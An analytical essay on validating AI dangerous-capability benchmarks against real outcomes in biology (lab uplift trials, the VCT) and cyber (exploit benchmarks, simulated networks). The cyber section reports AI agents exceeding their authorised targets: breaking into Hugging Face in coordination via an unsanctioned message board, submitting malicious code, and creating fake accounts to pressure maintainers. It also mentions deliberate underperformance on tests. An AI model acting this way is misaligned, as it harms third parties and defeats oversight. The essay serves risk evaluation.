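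Both sets of results can be right, because the tasks differ. On a question set, a novice can hand in the model's answer, so a gain on the VCT may mostly reflect the model's own score. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. In the laboratory, a participant has to describe the problem, recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand.

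The only set of tasks in which AI did not raise scores also fits this explanation. Participants designing a virus on a computer had the key research paper from the start, and they scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without AI. AI may add little once people have the right source. In the laboratory trial, both groups had websites and videos, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

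The novices lacked tacit knowledge (skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words), but they also got bad advice. In the cloning task, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the correct ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It also found that a 2026 model recommended the right fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones, so the trial's null result for cloning may already be out of date.

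Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or equipment might have helped. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed the result.

A large improvement in advice can also lead to few extra successes if another step is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of getting the right instructions from 20% to 60%, but only 10% of novices can carry them out. The completion rate then triples from 2% to 6%, but a trial the size of Active Site's would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

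How reassuring the null result is depends on which skills an attacker needs. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The cell culture result partly supports their argument, since more than half of the internet group learned that skill without a teacher or AI. But the low success rates for cloning and virus production suggest that the argument doesn't extend to every basic technique.

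### Validating a benchmark against uplift

To find a correlate of uplift, an evaluator needs several models with both a benchmark score and a laboratory result. The relation to test is

$$\text{uplift}_j = a + b \times \text{score}_j + \text{error}_j$$

where $j$ stands for one model. The benchmark is useful if $b$ is clearly positive and the errors are small. The Active Site trial provides less than one full data point for this, because participants could switch between models. It measured the uplift from a mixture, so it cannot test the prediction that novices do better with models that score higher on the VCT.

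Even if each future trial tested a single model, the evidence would build up slowly. If scores and uplift correlated at 0.90 across four trials, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from −0.45 to almost 1. With eight trials, it would run from 0.53 to 0.98. METR proposes a trial about every six months, so eight trials would take about four years.

Each uplift figure is also imprecise. In the Active Site trial, the standard error of the difference in completion was about 4 percentage points. If the true uplift varied between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability of the measured uplift would be 25 / (25 + 16), or 0.61. Even a benchmark that tracked true uplift perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.78 (the square root of 0.61) with measured uplift.

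A single trial could test several models. METR notes that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But dividing the same participants among more models makes each estimate less precise. A trial with four AI groups and one internet group, each the size of a group in Active Site's trial, would need 384 people.

Using both old and new models would widen the range of scores and make a relation between scores and uplift easier to detect. But the models would also differ in general ability, which would make almost any benchmark look valid, even a history exam. To show that virology questions measure something beyond general ability, the evaluator would need models with similar general ability but different virology scores, and would have to find that the higher-scoring models give more uplift. The filtered and unfiltered models that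 O'Brien and colleagues trained differ in this way, but they are probably too weak to help anyone in a laboratory.

Companies also release models faster than researchers can run trials. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, and participants gained access to two of them. By the time researchers establish a relation between scores and uplift, people may be using AI agents instead of chatbots, or developers may have trained models in ways that raise scores without making the models more helpful. Evaluators would have to keep checking the relation with new trials.

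METR accepts that trial results will often arrive after a model's release, provided the developer can still tighten its safeguards. This does not work for open models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. It also works only if the extra risk in the meantime is tolerable.

Most proposals concern novices, but an attacker with some training might ask better questions and notice more errors. A trial with experts would be harder to run because suitable people are scarce and success at new research is hard to define. A benchmark that tracked novices' uplift might not track experts' uplift, because an expert may need help with only one difficult step.

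### Using participants' recorded failures

Getting more information from completed trials is cheaper. SecureBio suggests matching participants' failures, and their successes with AI help, to benchmark items about the same skill. If one model led people into a common mistake and a newer model would not have, the newer model should score higher on the items about that mistake.

For the cloning task, researchers could collect participants' questions about which DNA fragments to use. Experts would mark each answer right or wrong without knowing which model gave it. The researchers could then put the same questions to newer models and compare the results with the models' scores on cloning benchmarks. A trial with 77 AI users can provide hundreds of these questions, though they all come from the same participants and a few models. If researchers write new benchmark items based on the wrong answers,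 they should hold back some of the recordings to test the items. Otherwise, the items will match the recordings simply because the researchers designed them to.

The work by Rodriguez and colleagues is a start because it compares the accuracy of advice across generations of models, but more accurate advice does not necessarily lead to more success. In the Active Site trial, 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded at cloning. Suppose the recordings showed that 40 of the 65 who failed had received wrong advice at a decisive step, and that a newer model would have advised 30 of them correctly. The success rate would have risen from 16% to 55% if all 30 had then succeeded, but it would have stayed at 16% if they had all failed at the next step. Replaying conversations cannot show which outcome is closer to the truth, because people would have asked different questions after getting better answers.

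The recordings can at least show which items deserve attention. If most failures came from choosing materials, questions about rare facts in virology are unlikely to predict uplift, however difficult they are. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a newer benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. It uses raw data partly because tests built on published charts may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Nobody has yet shown that scores on these tasks correlate with uplift.

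### Later trials and chemistry

No new laboratory trial with people appears to have come out in the second half of 2026. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies mainly on the Active Site trial for evidence on novices in the laboratory. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only slow change, with a median prediction for the AI group of 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how much the advice on cloning had improved.

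None of the laboratory studies described here tested chemistry. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* mentions chemical synthesis only as a skill that future trials could cover. Results from cell culture and cloning are a poor guide to chemical synthesis because the techniques and likely mistakes are different. In a chemistry trial, researchers could ask novices to make a harmless compound and measure its yield and purity. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the yield of a non-toxic stand-in, for studying an attacker who needs a minimum quantity of a purified toxin. Measuring yield and purity would also let researchers learn from the partial success of participants who fell short of the target.

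## Using real vulnerabilities and intrusions as a partial outcome for cyber tests

A cyber test can use the real target, whereas a laboratory trial has to substitute a harmless virus for a dangerous one. A copy of a web browser on an isolated computer has the same flaws as the browser people use, and an AI agent can attack it without hurting anyone. In 2026 agents also broke into real outside systems during tests, so cyber testers have a few observed outcomes to compare with their scores.

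These outcomes are only a partial criterion, because all of the 2026 intrusions were far less harmful than the catastrophes that worry developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.

### A ladder of cyber tests

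The table orders cyber tests by how closely they resemble a real attack. The results come from Kassianik and colleagues, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models.

| Kind of test | Example | Recent result | What a real attack would add |
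|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | WMDP, cyber section | No late-2026 score for a leading model appears to be public | Using the knowledge |
| Hacking challenges | Cybench | GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% | Software that nobody designed to be solvable |
| Known flaws in real software | ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra exploited 42.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% | Finding the flaw and getting past defences |
| Simulated networks | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in none | People and tools that watch for intruders |
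| Newly found flaws | FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol 34 | A victim's own network and response |

The lower rungs no longer distinguish the leading models. OpenAI has retired its internal hacking challenges and CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because both are saturated. Results from different rungs are also hard to compare when safeguards differ. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% on Cybench because it refused 90.6% of attempts, but it exploited 30.3% of ExploitGym flaws when OpenAI tested it without production safeguards.

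*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (which runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to build an attack that runs the agent's code on the target and retrieves a hidden flag.

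With a two-hour limit and the standard defences off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. OpenAI's later figures come from a revised set of 869 flaws and a limit on output instead of time, so the rise from Mythos Preview's 17% to GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% may not be due to better models alone. The benchmark's makers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks and GPT-6 Astra about 65%, assuming that the same share of the revised set is exploitable.

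An attack counts as a success only if the agent used the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview had 157 successes under this rule and GPT-5.5 had 120. The gap was smaller when flags captured by any route were counted, at 226 and 210. The stricter count is a better measure of skill at exploiting a given flaw, but the looser one is more relevant to hazard, although agents may have remembered some of the other flaws from old software.

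Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Scores without defences therefore overstate what these models could do to a well-maintained system. They also understate the relative difference between the models, since Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without defences and 2.1 times as many with them.

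Tests that use old flaws can reward a model for remembering them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 older V8 flaws, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI then built a version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and the new version appears to count only full success. According to OpenAI, the new version has 20 flaws, so the margin of error on the 39.0% is about ±21 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead is still unlikely to be due to chance.

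Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its success rate on this network between 76% and 100% but is weak evidence about any other network.

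FrontierCyber tests models on current products with no planted flaws, though a model can solve some challenges by using a known flaw. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the seven in the elite group. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Apart from the elite group, the predicted order mostly did not hold, so Irregular may not yet know what makes a target hard for a model. Some of the differences could also be due to chance.

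Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did. In OpenAI's laboratory, GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours, and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular worked without public internet access. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". A score of zero at the hardest level can therefore reflect the test conditions as much as the model.

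### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill and reached different conclusions about the two.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks for exploiting flaws into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's analyses of attacks on real software also showed a large improvement. The agreement between different tests and results on real software is convergent evidence.

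The evidence on finding flaws was ambiguous. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure software, so people may have found more flaws because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

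"Cyber capability" therefore seems to cover two abilities that can improve at different rates. Epoch AI's evidence does not quite prove this, because it comes from benchmarks for one ability and mostly from field reports for the other. As in Campbell and Fiske's matrix, the difference in method could be mistaken for a difference in ability.

OpenAI's September results help because they include benchmarks for both finding and exploiting flaws. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in browser software, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%. With 183 flaws in the test, that gap could be due to chance. On exploiting recent flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. This fits the split between finding and exploiting, although SEC-Bench Pro also leaves less room for improvement. A single cyber score would hide this difference, which matters to defenders because faster exploitation leaves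 them less time to install a fix.

### What earlier scores would have predicted about the intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. ExploitGym's results from May would have suggested that leading agents could break into some real software. They also showed that GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags through a flaw other than the assigned one. But those results gave no indication that agents would cooperate on this scale or attack another company.

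Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the agents' earlier scores with their success in the break-in. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results are useful evidence about the models' conduct, but a test designed around a known incident cannot count as having predicted it.

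In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. An evaluator could have inferred from this that similar models might enter weakly defended real systems. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration that no test score could have predicted had connected them to the internet.

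Anthropic's assessment covered the models' judgement but not whether benchmarks had forecast their success, so the intrusions did not validate any of the cyber tests. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites these recent incidents in cyber evaluations as a reason for raising its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

The AI Security Institute's October account describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Scores on ExploitGym or Cybench would have predicted little about this behavior, because deceiving a maintainer is a different skill from exploiting a flaw in a program. The institute replayed the scenario with other Claude models and found that newer ones attacked less. The replay compared conduct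 across models but did not test whether earlier benchmark scores predicted that conduct.

A model may also behave differently from one test to another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in independent evaluations GPT-6 Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks and created fake identities. An evaluator who relied on the model's 0% result in OpenAI's test would not have expected this.

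The intrusions help somewhat with validation because they contradict the claim that agents' hacking skill works only in artificial challenges. But they provide almost no evidence that a model with a higher score is more likely to cause an intrusion, and an evaluator would need that evidence to use them as a criterion.

### Why intrusions are hard to count

The number of intrusions on record depends on much more than skill:

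$$\text{reported intrusions} = \text{runs with access} \times P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds}) \times P(\text{reported})$$

The third factor is the chance of success among runs that try, and the fourth is the chance that someone reports an intrusion. Most cyber benchmarks measure only the third. Suppose two models each have 1,000 runs with internet access and every intrusion becomes public. The more skilled model tries to break in on 2% of runs and succeeds in half of those attempts, which gives 10 intrusions. The other tries on 20% of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, which gives 20. The less skilled model looks twice as dangerous, and an evaluator who knew only the totals might conclude that the benchmark had ranked the models in the wrong order.

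Nobody publishes the number of runs in which an agent had access to a real system and did nothing, or tried and failed. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) notes that the early records of the Hugging Face break-in and of Anthropic's first three cases do not establish how often such incidents recur. Reporting is also selective. Those three cases came from a review of Anthropic's evaluations, and a company that never reviewed its records would have nothing to disclose. Criminals have even less reason to report their attempts.

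Testers and public users have different access to a model. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's usual safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. A model could therefore score high without safeguards while users of its public version carry out few intrusions, and the score would still measure its skill accurately.

Defenders also react to test results. The AI Security Institute says its simulated networks have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Real organisations have at least some of these and can improve them after a worrying result. As Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to Zero Energy by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. If they strengthen their defences enough to prevent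 intrusions, the test will look like a false alarm.

### Checking scores against later discoveries

Newly found flaws are a better outcome to study than intrusions, because researchers can control access and count the failures. There is a precedent in *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws. Its makers also had agents search 431 open-source projects, where they found 25 previously unknown flaws. To check a benchmark, researchers would need a separate count for each model and scores fixed in advance:

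1. Choose about 20 models with a wide range of ability and from several companies, in versions without safeguards. Record their scores on the cyber benchmarks and on an index of general ability before the search starts.
2. Copy several hundred programs as they stood on one date, later than any model's knowledge cutoff. Give every model the same copies, tools and budget, with no internet access.
3. Keep a record of every attempt, including refusals, failures and false alarms.
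4. Report the flaws privately to the programs' maintainers. Over the next year, count those that the maintainers confirm, merging duplicates and noting severity.
5. Test whether the earlier scores predict the counts.

Equal budgets would remove the main uncertainty in Epoch AI's evidence, which was that organisations may have found more flaws because they spent more. Identical copies matter too, because later models would face a harder task if the strongest model searched first and the maintainers fixed what it found.

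For model $j$, the researchers could fit

$$\log(\text{expected flaws}_j) = a + b \times \text{score}_j + c \times \text{general ability}_j$$

If $b$ is clearly positive, the cyber score predicts discoveries better than general ability alone. Researchers should fit the equation separately for tests of finding flaws and tests of exploiting them. If the two abilities differ, a test like SEC-Bench Pro should predict discoveries better than ExploitGym does.

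Low counts would make it hard to tell models apart. At CyberGym's rate of one flaw per 17 projects, a model searching 100 programs would find about six. A count of six is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 2 to 13, so the study could not reliably distinguish that model from one that found 12. Counts of 25 and 50 would be far enough apart to distinguish two models. Current models probably find more flaws than those of 2025, but the study would still need hundreds of programs. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per ExploitGym task, and at that price one model could search 400 programs for $14,000. Checking the reports would probably cost more, because people would have to do much of it.

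Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so the researchers could not say what share each model missed. They could get a partial answer from the flaws that other people disclose over the following year. Suppose outsiders disclosed 80 flaws in the copied versions, and one model had already found 20 of them while another had found 5. The first model would have done better on a list that neither model had produced. But if the outsiders had used the first model, the comparison would favour it, because it would tend to find the same flaws again. The researchers would therefore need to know how each outsider found each flaw, which public records often leave out.

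The study could add an outcome closer to an attack by asking the models to exploit the confirmed flaws on copies of the software with standard defences switched on. Most of these flaws would have no public exploit, so the models could gain little from memory. The researchers would also have to secure the test environment against the models, since the 2026 intrusions began in tests.

The AI Security Institute is better placed than any single developer to run the study because it has already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with their cyber safeguards off, and it expects to test leading models from other companies on its simulated networks.

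## Writing the validity argument and limiting the claim

Even with good studies, a developer still has to decide which claims a test score supports. A validity argument is the written chain of inferences from a score to a claim, with the evidence for each link. Kane advises writing down every inference and looking for the weakest. The table sets out such a chain for Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the VCT.

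| Link | Assumption | Supporting evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the score to the expected score on similar questions | The questions are a fair sample and the answer key is right | The model leads the experts by 36 points, with a margin of about ±6 if Anthropic used all 279 questions | Few outsiders can check the key, and another answer format could change the result |
| From the expected score to troubleshooting ability | The model could find the fault without a list of statements | Blind guessing rarely works, and another model, Beam, beat experts both here and on open-ended biology questions | Nobody appears to have published a test with the statements shown and the experiment hidden |
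| From ability to usefulness to an attacker | A novice could describe the problem and carry out the advice | AI raised novices' VCT scores from 0.051 to 0.277 | In the Active Site trial, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks with AI and 6.6% without it |
| From usefulness to a decision on safeguards | Safeguards prevent more harm than they cause | A wrong all-clear could cost far more than a false alarm | Safeguards also hinder legitimate research, and attackers may find help elsewhere |

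Answer format has already affected a real comparison between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of the VCT with only one correct option per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable. When SecureBio used the harder multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A validity file therefore has to name the version and format of the test, and the experts' scores have to come from the same format.

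The weapon claim depends on every step before it, so a score cannot support the claim more strongly than it supports the least certain step. If an evaluator is 40% sure, as in the earlier example, that a model with this skill would get a novice to a weapon, the VCT gives the claim at most 40% support. Only evidence about usefulness, such as a larger laboratory trial, could raise that limit, so a longer test would not.

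This ceiling applies only to claims, and a decision to add safeguards can be justified even when the claim is uncertain. For example, a 40% chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon is more than enough reason to add them.

### What the evidence allows a report to say

On this evidence, a report could defend two sentences:

- "Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT's written troubleshooting questions, well above the 22% average of the experts who took the test."
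- "We cannot rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic training to make a biological weapon, so we are applying safeguards."

It could not defend these:

- "Mythos 5.1 can guide a novice through making a biological weapon."
- "A model that scores 10% on the VCT adds no biological risk."

"Mythos 5.1 troubleshoots virology experiments better than experts" is a closer call, because it also needs results from open-ended questions.

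The statement that a developer cannot rule out a risk is perhaps too easy to defend, because the developer could write it about a model it had never tested. It is informative only if the report also states which results would have ruled the risk out.

### Ruling out and ruling in

SecureBio argues that benchmarks can help rule out a risk. If a properly elicited model does badly and clearly lacks certain knowledge, people can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding danger. Luca Righetti argued in 2024 that a model that fails a test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so companies replace each passed test with a harder one. He worried that models would soon match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly protection.

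Whether a pass or a fail is more informative depends on how hard the test is compared with the harmful task. In an invented example, an evaluator starts by assuming a 30% chance that a model is dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, good elicitation | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
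| Easy test, poor elicitation | 70% | 60% | 33% | 24% |
| Hard, realistic test | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

SecureBio and Righetti are both right about the easy test with good elicitation. Failing it nearly removes the suspicion that a model is dangerous, while passing it adds little to that suspicion. If elicitation is poor, a fail is hardly reassuring. Passing a hard, realistic test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing one is weak evidence that it is safe.

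A low score can rule out a risk only if an attacker couldn't succeed without the tested ability. The evaluators must also have worked at least as hard as an attacker would to get good answers from the model, and must have checked for refusals and deliberate underperformance. The VCT is so difficult, even for experts, that a model that scores 10% might still give a novice sound advice about ordinary laboratory problems. Reed and colleagues suggest that performance below human experts can be a natural threshold for ruling out risk, but that makes sense only for a test that most experts pass.

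A high score can establish danger only if the test closely resembles the harmful act. Righetti imagined a trial in which each non-expert gets $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and about three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Unlike participants in the Active Site trial, they would also have to buy their own equipment. He left open whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough to act on. In the Active Site trial, the AI group and the internet group both succeeded at about that rate, so a useful pass mark has to be based on the difference between the groups.

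### How developers worded their decisions in 2026

Developers largely avoided the standoff Righetti feared by acting before they had proof. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because better scores meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a similar precaution.

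The 2026 system cards continue this practice. Anthropic writes that it "treats" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Evidence like that in the VCT file is enough to support this wording, because it describes a policy without claiming that the model can help a novice build a weapon.

The next threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to make a novel weapon. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to MCNAIR, the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on the model's failures in strategic judgement, original thinking and technical guidance when people tried to misuse it. Designing a novel weapon is very hard, so these failures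 are weaker evidence of safety than failures on an easier task would be.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic nevertheless introduced protective measures for both kinds of risk. The essay proposes warning levels between the thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. These levels would suit the evidence better, because a test of one step can support a claim about that step even if it doesn't support a claim about a whole weapon.

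OpenAI first announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", then asserted that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026). One way for a model to meet OpenAI's definition of that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Cyber tests can closely resemble this task, so passing one is far more informative than passing a test of written virology questions.

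### What STREAM and the EU Code ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. Threat relevance: the threat the test concerns, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question.
2. Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, and checks on the answer key and the graders.
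3. Elicitation: the model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the prompts, tools and computing budget.
4. Performance: average or maximum scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
5. Baselines: who the human participants were, how they did and under what conditions, or a reason for having none.
6. Interpretation: the conclusion, the results that would have changed it, and any notable disagreements.

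In the example for the item on ruling in and out, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, while a higher score would only mean that more testing is needed. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party, which vouches for it in the report.

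STREAM is a standard for grading evaluation reports, so a report on a badly flawed evaluation can get full marks if it describes the evaluation fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven, which include providing sample questions, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have falsified the conclusion. For example, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any, so readers could not tell whether the questions required recall or planning. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the results are a baseline and don't show how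 well the 2026 system cards meet the criteria.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for evaluations as well as reporting. Developers may show that they comply with the AI Act by means other than the Code, and enforcement began in August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Developers who sign the Code commit to evaluations with internal validity (accurate results within the test setting), external validity (results that can stand in for behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. Their elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could achieve. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The reports must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the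 risk would no longer hold. With some exceptions, developers must also use independent external evaluators.

The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and other uncertainties, such as the past accuracy of similar assessments, which is unknown for biological weapons.

Neither STREAM nor the Code specifically asks for a choices-only test, a comparison with general ability, an experiment that removes the relevant knowledge, or evidence that higher scores go with more uplift in the laboratory. STREAM asks only for a brief justification of why the test suits the capability. The Code allows a developer to show external validity by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. This documentation describes the gap between a test and an attack but doesn't measure it. A developer could therefore meet every STREAM criterion with a virology test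 that tracks only general ability.

### When validity evidence expires

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's high rating led OpenAI to introduce stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and more monitoring. Safeguards cost money, and they can also make a model less useful to customers, as they did with Fable 5. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer lower scores, and SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on a hazard test while the model's underlying ability kept growing.

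Under the EU Code, a developer can skip the independent external evaluation if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. To qualify, the model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and hazardous capability. The condition on general capability makes the exemption harder to exploit, because lowering the virology score alone would not be enough. But short hazard tests can easily miss a real difference between two models, so the developer needs the wide safety margin specified in the Code.

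A developer could lower a score without obvious cheating by putting less effort into elicitation, reporting only the results of a model with its safeguards on, or filtering its training data. Suppose filtering lowers a model's VCT score from 50% to 35% but its score on a private open-ended virology test only from 40% to 38%. The filter probably removed text resembling the VCT's sources without removing much troubleshooting ability. Researchers who estimated this model's ability from its VCT score, using the relation they found in earlier models, would then underestimate what it can do.

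Evidence can also become outdated without anyone trying to influence a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, which reports tests of disallowed content, says that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable because datasets, graders and policies change. SecureBio notes that models usually saturate a benchmark within a few generations, which limits how thoroughly anyone can validate it.

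The EU Code requires developers to update their reports if something materially undermines the external validity of their evaluations, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A validity file should define the triggers for a new check more precisely. For the VCT file, these should include a new version of the test, training data filtered for virology, and a move from chatbots to agents that can run laboratory equipment. The results of the Active Site trial need the earliest review, because newer models already give better advice on cloning.
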